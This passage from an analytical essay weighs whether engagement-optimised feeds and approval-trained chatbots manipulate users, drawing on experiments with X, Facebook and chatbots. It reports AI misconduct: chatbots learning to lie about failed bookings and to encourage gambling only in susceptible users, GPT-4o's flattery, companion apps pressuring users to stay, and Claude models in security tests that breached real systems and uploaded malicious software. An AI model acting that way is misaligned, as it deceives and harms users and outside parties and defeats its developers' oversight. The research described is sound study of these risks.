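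Cai and colleagues confirm that noise is a difficulty, because events outside the app affect when people return, and a return may not come for hours or days. They dealt with it partly by comparing each return time with a prediction. In live use, the full system still increased how often people opened the app by 0.45% after 100 days, compared with an older method of setting the same weights.

Kuaishou's system sets eight weights in the ranking formula, for predictions such as watch time, likes and comments, rather than choosing videos directly. It could favour videos that provoke comments, for instance, but adjusting weights is a crude way to carry out the sort of plan that the simulated political feed learned.

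*Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes a system with a similar aim, to build lasting relationships between viewers and video creators. In a test on 20% of Kuaishou's users, it raised average watch time by 0.131% and weekly retention by 0.021%.

*RecoMind* (2025) more directly compares a reinforcement-learning system that looks ahead with one that maximises only the next response. In a test with 40 million users of a video platform, the system that looked ahead increased the number of videos watched by 8.85% and the number watched for at least ten seconds by 15.81%. But it looked ahead only within a single session, and a feed can gain over a session by varying its items or holding back a favourite, without changing what anybody wants. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step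 Off-Policy Correction* (2026) also reports gains from maximising the return over a whole session, but its figures are estimates from recorded data.

A company can get long-horizon behaviour from a system that looks short-horizon. *Improving Long-Term Metrics in Recommendation Systems using Short-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that an algorithm which maximises only its immediate reward will find the best long-run strategy if that reward includes the right bonus for future value. In the two-item example, with 99 items to come, showing item X once adds about four later clicks on average. If engineers add those four clicks to X's score, a feed that picks the item with the higher score will choose X.

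Pinterest now does something close to this. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes training a recommender on whether people go back to images they saved. In a two-month test with about 12 million users in each group, clicks on revisited images rose by 0.95–1.42%. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes a broader scheme that Pinterest runs in its home feed, search, related images and notifications. The ranking score is still largely a weighted sum of predictions, but some of them are about what the user will do later in the session.

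The team chose those predictions by studying which behaviours came before a lasting rise in visits. Saving images and exploring a subject in depth did, while skimming many subjects was a poor sign once the team allowed for how much people had seen. The scheme also gives extra weight in training to images that people engage with but that are unlike their established interests. That raised the share of weekly users with two or more kinds of interest by 0.18%. Pinterest is trying to widen what people do on the site, which is nearly the opposite of making them narrow and extreme. The company's figures would look the same whether the scheme gives people new tastes or uncovers old ones.

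These results all measure activity, which can rise because a system has learned to please its users or because it has learned to change them. Most of the gains are a fraction of one percent, which is consistent with the view that users' present tastes matter far more than anything a feed can do to alter them. But the gains are averages, and watch time would rise by 0.13% whether everyone watched 0.13% more or one person in a thousand watched 130% more and nobody else changed.

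Russell's claim is therefore too broad as a description of click-maximising feeds in general. It fits best where a company rewards a system for bringing people back over many visits, as Kuaishou does. Even there, the published gains don't show that the system learned to change what people want. To settle that, researchers would have to compare long-horizon and short-horizon feeds and track users' tastes both inside and outside the app.

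### Which changes are wrong?

A company that ran such a comparison would still have to decide which changes to prevent. In the two-item example, showing item X 100 times earns 84 clicks, compared with 50 for item A, so users seem much better off with X by their tastes at the time. By their original tastes, they are worse off with X, because each showing is worth 0.3, compared with 0.5 for A, which makes the totals 30 for X and 50 for A.

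Users' original tastes are a poor standard over any long period, because judging by them would penalize a video that got someone interested in birdwatching. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this and call the standard a very crude first proposal.

Carroll and colleagues' second standard, the tastes that a random feed would have produced, allows for people's tastes to develop. They would prefer to know how tastes would change if people could see everything available and choose for themselves, but no one can collect that data, so a random feed is a rough substitute. It isn't neutral, because what it shows depends on what other people have posted, and on a site full of conspiracy theories it would show plenty of them. It would also hardly ever have shown the future birdwatcher her video, so the measure could flag her new hobby as readily as someone else's new belief in a conspiracy theory.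 Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will penalise some harmless changes, and they treat a large departure from the safe shifts as a reason to investigate.

The method also infers tastes from what people choose in the moment. A man who clicks on gambling videos every night may wish he didn't, and his clicks won't reveal that wish. Asking him would help, but answers given after a user has changed aren't always enough, as with Russell's imagined user who becomes a neo-fascist and is glad of it.

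Kasirzadeh and Evans consider rewarding a feed according to a fixed model of the user's tastes, so that changing her actual tastes would not increase the reward. But people's tastes also change for reasons unrelated to the feed. If a user became interested in politics after an election, the feed would keep recommending posts that suited her old tastes. Updating the model from her clicks would let the feed adapt, but it would also restore the incentive to influence her.

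Krueger and colleagues focus on how a change comes about instead of judging the change itself. They want systems to have no incentive to change people, which is different from giving them an incentive to keep people the same. Under their approach, a reader could still change her mind because an article contained a good argument, as long as the feed hadn't picked the article for its effect on her later clicks. This rule is attractive because engineers could apply it without deciding which opinions are good. But it would also permit the feed that shows item X because 60% of users click it at once, however many of them the item changes.

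## What experiments with real users have found

Researchers program how much simulated users change, but they have to measure how much real users change. Most studies of real users have lasted from a few days to a few months and involved mainly Americans.

These studies bear on three claims that people often confuse. The first is that ranking by engagement shows people posts they would not choose on reflection. The second is that it changes their attitudes. The third is Russell's stronger claim that feeds make people more extreme and easier to predict. A feed could show someone many posts they would rather not have seen without changing their politics.

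Researchers usually report the effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much people or posts differ from one another. In a group with a bell-shaped spread, a shift of 0.1 SD moves someone from the middle past about 4% of the others.

### Would people choose what the feed shows them?

In February 2023, 806 American Twitter users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm had picked for them and the ten latest tweets from accounts they followed. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) shuffled the two sets together and asked each user to rate every tweet. Russell's centre, CHAI, paid for the study.

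The tweets the algorithm selected expressed more anger (by 0.47 SD) and more hostility between political camps (by 0.24 SD). After reading them, people felt angrier and thought worse of their political opponents (by 0.17 SD), but they also felt slightly happier.

The researchers also asked whether users wanted to see more tweets like each one. The algorithm's choices scored slightly higher than the latest tweets overall, by 0.06 SD, but lower among political tweets, by 0.18 SD. Twitter's own tests had found that people spend more time on the site with the algorithm than without it. The ranking therefore raised engagement while showing people political tweets they said they valued less. This supports the early steps of Russell's argument, that feeds maximise a proxy and that the proxy leaves something out.

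Milli and colleagues then built a feed from the ten tweets each user said they most wanted, out of about twenty collected. This feed was calmer and less partisan, almost entirely because it dropped tweets by the user's opponents and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the opponents stayed about as common as before. A feed that gave people what they asked for might be more pleasant but more one-sided. With only about twenty tweets to choose from, though, there may have been few civil ones from the other side.

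The study's main weakness is that it looked at each feed at a single moment. Earlier recommendations had probably influenced which accounts people followed, and therefore which "latest tweets" they saw, so the comparison may understate the algorithm's effect.

A later Stanford study, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), asked 715 American users of X about their values instead of their opinion of each post. The survey covered 19 values, from humility to hedonism, and the team scored posts in each person's "Following" and "For You" feeds for the same values (Stanford HAI, *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You*, 2026). The algorithm was more likely to promote posts into "For You" if they clashed with a user's values than if they matched them. The researchers attribute this to people engaging more with posts they disagree with, and to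 the algorithm treating an angry reply as a sign that the user wants more such posts.

In an article republished by Stuff, the researchers say X was most likely to promote posts about upholding tradition, following rules or keeping society safe. 404 Media reported in *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) that Democrats got more of the posts that clashed with their values. The reasons remain unclear, though a general slant towards traditional values might be one of them.

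A list of values is a rough guide to what someone wants to read. A man who cares about tradition may enjoy a good argument against it, but that post would count as a mismatch in the survey. Some of the same researchers also built a tool that lets people rank their feeds by chosen values. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that the new order was almost unrelated to the engagement order. The average rank correlation was 0.06, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Yet people who set several values at once recognised the resulting feed only 61.5% of the time, so two very different orders can seem similar to the reader.

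A system that accurately predicts replies and ranks posts by them would produce the same mismatch even if users' tastes never changed.

### Taking the algorithm away

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta ran large experiments on Facebook and Instagram, and published the main results in 2023. They gave some users a chronological feed, and in other tests removed reshared posts or showed people less from sources that shared their politics. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of these changes had a detectable effect on polarisation or other political attitudes. People given the chronological feed saw substantially different political content and used the platforms less, but surveys taken between two weeks and three months after the start detected no change in their attitudes.

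This weakened the popular view that feed algorithms push people towards extremes. If they do, we might expect three months without the algorithm to make some people somewhat less extreme.

Milli and colleagues point out that when an experiment changes one person's feed, everyone else keeps posting for the old one. Suppose a politician has learnt that furious posts spread further. Her followers will see furious posts in either kind of feed, so comparing the two feeds won't measure the algorithm's effect on her. The Wall Street Journal described this kind of effect when it reported that European parties had turned negative after Facebook's 2018 change.

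A company can also change its algorithm in the middle of a study without the researchers knowing. Bagchi and colleagues argued in 2024 that emergency changes around the election had made the feed less prone to misinformation than usual during the Facebook experiment. If so, the experiment compared a chronological feed with an atypical algorithm, and the results are weaker evidence about Facebook in an ordinary month.

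The best-supported objection is that switching an algorithm off may not undo the effects it had while it was on.

### Switching the algorithm on

In 2023, X users could choose between a chronological feed and an algorithmic one, which made it possible to test this. That summer, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues recruited 4,965 active American users for *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026). About a quarter of them were already using the chronological feed. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one feed or the other for seven weeks, without X's cooperation.

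People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became more conservative on current issues, by 0.12 standard deviations on an overall index. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans stress, such as immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable. They were also 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively. People who switched the other way hardly changed, which matches the Meta results.

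Gauthier and colleagues found a likely reason in the accounts people followed. The algorithm showed users more conservative posts, more posts from political activists, and fewer from news organisations. Users who had just switched to it began following conservative activists. Their chronological feeds would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of similar users who had never switched. Someone who later turns the algorithm off still follows those accounts, and so still sees much of the political content that the algorithm introduced.

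The Meta experiments may therefore have found nothing because the algorithm's effects were already in place when they began. However, this extends a finding from one platform to two others, and the evidence from X is itself limited. Only 1,206 participants started on the chronological feed, and because choosing it took some effort, they may react to an algorithm differently from other people. The results held when the researchers reweighted their data for age, education and similar traits, but the researchers could not adjust for personality. They also relied on most participants' own reports that they had stayed on the assigned feed.

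The effect on opinion also depends on whose algorithm it is. Elon Musk owned X by then, although an earlier study had found that Twitter's ranking already favoured right-wing posts in 2016, before he bought it. The algorithm of a platform with a different slant could shift people's opinions in another direction, or not at all.

### Does a less hostile feed make people less hostile?

Other researchers have left the platforms' algorithms running and reordered the results. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that did this in the summer of 2024 with a browser extension for 1,256 users of X. A language model picked out political posts that combined at least four kinds of hostility, such as support for political violence or contempt for the other party. These posts made up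 about a tenth of the average participant's feed. After three days with no changes, the extension spent a week moving these posts down for some participants and adding more of them for others.

Participants rated their feelings about the other party on a "thermometer" from 0 to 100. Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended 2.1 degrees warmer than their comparison group, though the true effect could be anything from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees. Those who saw more ended 2.5 degrees colder. Anger rose or fell by about five points out of 100 while people were reading, but the researchers found no significant change in emotions when they surveyed people afterwards. They took their final measurements the day after the experiment ended, so the study does not show how long the warmer feelings lasted. Nearly three-quarters of participants said the extension had no effect on their experience.

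That is good evidence that the content of a feed affects how people feel about their opponents, at least briefly. It's weaker evidence against engagement ranking, because the hostile posts got no more engagement than milder political ones, though political posts got more than other posts. On these figures, an algorithm that ranks by engagement would promote hostile posts mostly because they are political.

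The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) organised a much longer test. Its challenge, described in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2024), offered $60,000 in prizes for algorithms that might make social media better for society. From September 2024 to February 2025, Stray and colleagues tested three winning entries and two designs of their own on 9,386 people who used Facebook, X or Reddit on a desktop computer. One design promoted posts that showed compassion, curiosity or careful reasoning, and another also demoted insults and outrage. The winning entries replaced some political posts with ones likely to appeal to both parties or to challenge stereotypes about them, or added news from reliable outlets with varied politics.

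Taken together, the new algorithms reduced hostility between the parties by 0.027 SD. The gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one shrank by 1.5 degrees out of 100, partly because they felt less warmly towards their own side. Stray and colleagues compare this with the gap's long-run growth in the United States, about 0.6 degrees a year, so the change reversed roughly two and a half years of growth. The comparison is fair, but the change equals that many years partly because the gap has grown slowly.

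The team had registered ten main outcomes in advance and found significant effects on three. Support for political violence, empathy for the other side and knowledge of the news did not detectably change. Testing ten outcomes at the usual threshold makes at least one false positive quite likely, and the hostility result only just reached significance. Chance is a less convincing explanation, though, because all five algorithms moved hostility in the same direction and the size of the effect was close to what Piccardi and colleagues had found.

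The effects on the companies' business were small and mixed. People spent about 22 seconds a day less on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. If X's ranking had already maximised desktop time, outsiders with a browser extension could not have raised it. Real feeds may therefore be further from the maximiser in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem than their reputation suggests. The increase on X also makes the incentive argument harder to apply to that company, since a less divisive feed might cost it little, although desktop time is only part of what earns it money.

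Users reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly in the groups that saw added news or posts that challenged stereotypes. But adding news was also one of the two designs that most clearly reduced hostility. A machine that tried to learn users' preferences from their reactions might well have dropped the added news.

The experiment probably understates what a platform could achieve, because it couldn't change feeds on phones, where most people use social media, or change what anyone else posted. But many participants dropped out before the last survey, though those who left looked much like those who stayed. The experiment also doesn't establish that ordinary ranking caused the hostility, since a different feed could reduce hostility that had another cause.

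### Are users becoming more extreme?

Audits of YouTube count against the best-known story about radicalisation, in which the site's recommendations routinely turn moderate viewers into extremists by leading them down "rabbit holes" from ordinary videos to extremist ones. According to Milli and colleagues, the audits found that people often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, which suggests that many of them were looking for such material. Gauthier and colleagues summarise the research on YouTube and Google's search engine as finding little evidence of "filter bubbles", in which people see only views like their own. The audits don't rule out an earlier influence, because a subscription may have begun with a recommendation, much as X users who were new to the algorithm came to follow activists it had shown them.

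The X experiment is the strongest evidence that an algorithm can move people's views, but even its results don't match Russell's account very well. If he is right, left-wing users should move left and right-wing users should move right. On X, views shifted in only one direction. The shift seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats stayed about where they were, although the sample was too small to be sure. That looks more like the effect of a slanted feed than of a system that adapts its influence to each user. However, X also gave extra prominence to activists from each user's own side, including for Democrats, which fits the theory better.

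Switching X's algorithm on or off also had almost no effect on party loyalty or dislike of the other party, with estimates within 0.004 standard deviations of zero. A summary from the University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that political identities may take much longer to shift than opinions about the news. That is plausible, but the experiment gives no evidence for it.

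Leaving a platform altogether seems to do more. Gauthier and colleagues cite one experiment in which people who gave up Facebook in 2018 became less polarised. In another, during the 2020 election, giving it up appeared to reduce support for Trump, but the result missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance. People who quit Facebook also lose their friends' posts, groups and arguments with strangers, so these studies can't isolate the effect of the ranking.

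None of these experiments tested whether users became easier to predict, so even a clear rise in extremism wouldn't confirm Russell's explanation for it. Because X's ranking optimizes mostly for short-term responses, the test Kasirzadeh and Evans proposed suggests that the change in opinion on X could easily be a side effect of showing people posts they were likely to click.

### Do small nudges add up?

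Russell's defenders can reply that a feed can influence people over years and needs to move them only slightly each day. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a version of this idea with chatbots in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They gave 3,160 people access to a chatbot for eight weeks. One group's chatbot quietly argued against the user's view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. A second group had an ordinary chatbot, and a third had an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation.

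Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 SD, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 SD, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that experiments which assign people to persuasive conversations probably exaggerate the danger to democracy, since people outside an experiment don't have to sit through a chatbot's argument.

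Much of an open conversation's effect usually wears off, so the lasting difference may be smaller. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that between 36% and 42% of the effect remained after a month. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI moved opinions by 12.9 points immediately after a conversation, but only 1.9 points remained when researchers contacted people again in September 2026. If the 21 points faded in the same proportion as in the 2026 study, about 3 would be left.

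Fading matters even more for nudges, because it determines whether their effects accumulate. Suppose a system gives someone the same small push every week, and the total effect after eight weeks is 1 point, as in the experiment. The table shows what happens later under three invented assumptions.

| What happens to each push | After 8 weeks | After 1 year | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| It never fades | 1 point | 6.5 points | 32.5 points |
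| Half of what is left fades every four weeks | 1 point | 1.3 points | 1.3 points |
| One-seventh is permanent and the rest fades as above | 1 point | 2.5 points | 8.2 points |

Five years of pushes could transform public opinion if their effects never fade. If the effects fade completely, the total soon reaches a ceiling, because each new push only replaces what has worn off. An eight-week experiment can't tell these cases apart. The studies of persuasive conversations suggest that most of an effect fades, but perhaps not all of it, which would put the answer near the bottom row. No one knows whether the effect of a covert nudge fades at the same rate as that of an open argument.

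The chatbot experiment is therefore evidence against quick covert manipulation, but only weak evidence against the slow kind. The chatbot also argued against people's views, whereas a feed of the kind Russell describes would often push them further in the direction they already leaned. It had fixed instructions and a single topic, so it couldn't learn by trial and error which approach worked on whom. And the topic had to come up naturally, which may not have happened often.

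A feed can also make its influence last. X's algorithm moved opinion by 0.12 SD in seven weeks, more than three times the effect the covert chatbot had in eight, though the two studies measured different opinions. Once users had followed new accounts, those accounts kept posting. This renewed the influence every day, so a simple calculation of how an effect fades doesn't apply.

### What these studies could not measure

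The longest experiment here lasted six months, while many people have used algorithmic feeds for more than a decade. Outsiders have trouble running anything longer or larger because recruiting participants is expensive. CHAI expected to pay about $50,000 to test each algorithm in its challenge. The organisers had hoped for 15,000 participants and budgeted $20 for each person who installed the extension. According to the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *Experiment Launched! Project Midpoint Update*, recruiting through social media advertisements during the 2024 campaign cost $50 to $90 per person.

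Experiments with small samples can miss rare harms. If a feed radicalised one user in a thousand, moving that person by 2 SD, and had no effect on anyone else, the average would move by only 0.002 SD, far too little for any of these experiments to detect. There would be about nine such people in a study with 9,000 participants, and a million on a platform with a billion users.

The researchers also couldn't inspect the platforms' internal systems. They compared whole feeds, so they don't know which parts of the ranking formula produced an effect, or whether the company had tuned the formula to bring people back over months. None of the experiments compared a short-horizon feed with a long-horizon one, which a test of the manipulation claim would require.

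Testing whether a platform's ranking makes people more predictable would be easier than it sounds, because experiments can record how people react to what they see. Stray and colleagues recorded 196 million items that participants saw and 84 million likes, shares and other reactions to them. Researchers could train a model to predict each person's reactions early in such an experiment and again near the end, then check whether its errors shrank more under the platform's own ranking than under the alternatives. They would need to compare groups because a model gets better at predicting anyone as it collects more data about them.

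The full test would require a platform to assign some new users at random to a feed without engagement predictions, before any algorithm had influenced whom they followed, and keep them on it for several years. Researchers would survey both groups about their politics, ask which changes in themselves they welcomed, and check how well the same model predicted each group's clicks. Even then, both groups would be reading posts by people who write for the algorithm. To measure how the algorithm affects what people write, the company would have to change the ranking for entire countries or regions and compare them with others.

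## Chatbots trained on user approval as a test of the parallel

A feed can only sort posts, so experiments on feeds reveal little about what a more capable machine would do with an incomplete objective. Chatbots are a closer comparison because they can discuss almost any subject and write software, and many can now act on the internet. Companies also train some of them on users' reactions, as they do feeds. If Russell is right that feeds and more capable machines share a fault, it should show up in these chatbots too.

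### How a thumbs-up shapes a chatbot

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trains ChatGPT. Engineers begin with a model that has learned to continue text and train it to imitate ideal answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, software scores them on several reward signals, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. OpenAI weights each signal, much as a social media platform weights clicks and comments.

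Suppose a man asks whether he should spend his savings on opening a café. A frank answer scores 0.8 for accuracy and has a 50% chance of a thumbs-up, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and has a 70% chance. If accuracy has a weight of 1 and approval has a weight of *a*, the expected reward is 0.8 + 0.5*a* for the frank answer and 0.6 + 0.7*a* for the flattering one. Training favours the frank answer when *a* is below 1 and the flattering one when *a* is above 1.

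The man presses the button months before he finds out whether the café makes money. He also can't see everything the chatbot does, so he may reward a false report of success. And unlike a feed, a chatbot can write whatever sentence will please him most.

### Learning to pick out susceptible users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether training a chatbot on user approval would lead it to manipulate and deceive users. Micah Carroll and his coauthor Anca Dragan had worked with Russell on the simulation of users' shifting tastes. The team started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies from 1 to 10. The team trained the chatbot on the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-ups and the worst-rated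 sixteenth as thumbs-downs, then repeated the cycle.

| Setting | What pleased the simulated users | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful urge, such as gambling | Encourage the urge |
| Help with a booking | Hearing nothing about a failed booking | Claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on a risky choice | Taking the risk and enjoying it | Leave out the drawbacks |
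| Political questions | Agreement | Agree with even extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. But most people who seek help with gambling don't want encouragement to gamble, so the researchers made only some of the therapy users susceptible. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage them while giving everyone else sound advice.

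A chatbot can raise its average rating by encouraging only susceptible users, as an example with invented ratings shows. Suppose susceptible users rate an encouraging reply 9 and a frank one 5, while other users rate them 2 and 7. If 2% of users are susceptible, a chatbot that is frank with everyone averages 6.96, and one that encourages everyone averages 2.14. One that encourages only the susceptible users averages 7.04, a tiny gain over frankness that it can get only by telling users apart.

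At first the chatbot could identify susceptible users from notes on each user's character, some of which described the person as gullible. In a further test, with equal numbers of susceptible and other users, the researchers made favourite colour the only clue, and the chatbot learned to use it. When they gave both groups identical opening messages, the chatbot had to identify susceptible users during the conversation, and it made more mistakes. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with others.

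Neither remedy the researchers tried worked reliably. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce harm in the therapy setting, though it improved the chatbot's scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. They also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but it learned to steer people away from booking instead, which is harder to notice.

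As in the feed simulations, the researchers built in the weaknesses that training exploited. They decided what would please the users and made the booking tool fail every time. They didn't measure how common such weaknesses are among real users.

The study also separates two parts of Russell's argument by showing that an incomplete objective can produce manipulation without changing people's preferences. A feed gains from changing someone's tastes only over a long horizon, but this chatbot learned to manipulate people in conversations of one or two turns. It didn't need to change what they wanted, because it could exploit weaknesses they already had. Extending the horizon to as many as ten turns did not significantly increase harm, possibly because training became unstable.

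### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on Friday, April 25, 2025. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

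The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs. Other changes included the use of fresher data and of the chatbot's memory of past conversations. In what it calls an early assessment, OpenAI says it believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The company has not published a test that separates their effects.

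User approval misled OpenAI a second time when it decided whether to release the model. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company had no release test for flattery, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. Its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, so OpenAI released it despite the testers' concerns.

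OpenAI's chatbot update is a clearer case of a misspecified objective than most cases involving social media feeds. OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged flattery, so rewarding user approval conflicted with the company's stated aims as well as with users' interests. Critics who blame business incentives would point out that pleasing users is good for business, which may be why approval looked attractive as a training signal. But OpenAI withdrew the update within days, whereas Facebook kept most of its 2018 formula after its researchers reported the harm.

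### How much flattery people want

The problem continued after that update. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving someone or breaking the law. In experiments with 2,405 people, a single conversation with a flattering chatbot made participants less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it. According to the 2025 preprint of the same title, they also trusted that chatbot more and said they were more likely to use it again.

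Approval is a poor guide to accuracy. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave one model four sets of instructions. When a questioner kept pressing it to change its answers, the version told to put accuracy first was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the version with no special instructions and 8.7% for the most flattering one. About 400 people then discussed policy or worked on emails with one of the four versions. They rated the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, and the ordinary and flattering versions about the same. Participants had little chance to catch factual errors in these tasks, as in much everyday use.

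People may change their minds after acting on what a chatbot told them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined feedback on conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Conversations that risked distorting someone's beliefs, values or actions got a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. When the user's values or actions appeared to have been distorted, the share was well below average. But users whose beliefs had become distorted still gave more thumbs-ups than average, perhaps because they hadn't noticed.

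Other research casts doubt on the idea that people simply reward agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of human judgments that developers use in training. People preferred the more agreeable answer only slightly more often than the less agreeable one, and often when the user was right. The results depended heavily on who was judging. When a user made a mistaken moral claim, voters on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 percentage points, while judges in a collection that sought out people with diverse values favoured the less agreeable answer by 2.3 points.

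The same researchers also found that putting a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points across 14 models. This happens after training, so fixing the training objective might not be enough to prevent flattery.

Flattery doesn't always mislead people, either. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, had 1,500 people make decisions drawn from 30 tasks, such as investing money or dividing it with a stranger. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the person's initial leaning. Yet talking to it moved people away from their initial leanings, apparently because it also told them useful things they hadn't considered. Participants found a more flattering version less useful and less enjoyable.

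In both experiments, extra flattery did not increase approval. But Naveed and Fain's participants penalised the most accurate version, so training on approval may keep chatbots about as flattering as they are now without making them extremely flattering. This doesn't rule out the danger Williams and colleagues describe, because a chatbot could be moderately agreeable with most people and much worse with a few.

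### Companion chatbots built to keep people talking

Some companies have trained chatbots on engagement itself. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes an early system at Chai Research, a company that offers artificial friends and characters and is separate from Russell's CHAI. The researchers trained a model to predict signs of engagement, such as whether the user would send another message. The chatbot then drafted several replies, and the software sent the one with the highest score. A social media feed ranks posts the same way, except that here the chatbot wrote the options being ranked. The system made conversations up to 70% longer and raised the share of users who came back by more than 30%. The researchers took longer conversations as a sign of enjoyment and did not measure whether users were better off.

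*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) found that some companion apps send emotionally manipulative messages when people try to leave, and that these messages keep people talking. The finding doesn't establish whether the messages resulted from training on engagement or from a designer's instructions.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports on 2,026 British adults who talked to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal workings to make it seek a relationship with the user or avoid one. After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Over the month, participants grew sadder about ending their conversations, especially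 with the relationship-seeking versions. The month of use brought no detectable benefit to their mental or social health.

These results matter for OpenAI's response to the GPT-4o episode. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first post about the withdrawal, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. If OpenAI asks people how satisfied they are after a month, it should notice that the appeal of a friendly manner fades. But if it treats their return as a sign of satisfaction, it may reward attachment, and measuring over a longer period would then make the problem worse.

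The evidence that chatbot companionship causes harm is mixed. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues randomly varied how 981 people talked to a chatbot for four weeks and found no significant effect on loneliness or dependence. A Stanford study of users of the companion service Character.AI suggests that the risk may be greater for people with few friends, according to ICT Health's *AI companions may deepen loneliness among vulnerable users* (2026).

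### Training flattery out

Developers can reduce flattery when they look for it. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that Claude was excessively agreeable in 9% of conversations in which people asked for personal advice. The rate was 25% for relationships and 38% for spirituality. When people argued with Claude's first answer, the rate rose from 9% to 18%.

To train Claude to flatter users less, Anthropic invented relationship problems based on the ways people push back. Claude gave two responses to each, and another copy of Claude graded them against the company's written principles. Anthropic then tested the next model, Opus 4.7, by having it continue real conversations in which earlier versions had flattered the user. It flattered users half as often in conversations about relationships, and it also improved on other subjects. Anthropic can't say how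 much of the improvement came from the new training, because much else had changed between the models.

The written principles are another proxy for what people need, and an automated judge can misapply them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose values, such as empathy, that seemed likely to encourage flattery, and trained a small model with judges that stressed them. Its rate of inappropriate agreement was about 3 points higher than with judges told to play those values down. Engineers could still see the fault and revise the reward, and the chatbot did not interfere.

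### When models broke into real systems

More capable AI agents have caused harm that didn't involve flattery. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models got into real organisations' computer systems during security tests. The models had to find a hidden piece of information in a fictional company's system. They were told they had no internet access, but an outside partner had set up the tests wrongly and left the models connected.

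Anthropic had reported three of the incidents in July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and at first attributed them mainly to the set-up, because the models kept writing that everything around them was simulated. It later concluded that the models had explained away strong evidence to the contrary and pursued the task recklessly. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. When researchers replayed the episode with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable.

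The faulty set-up is the immediate cause, since Anthropic believes that none of this would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet. But differences between the models also mattered. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1.

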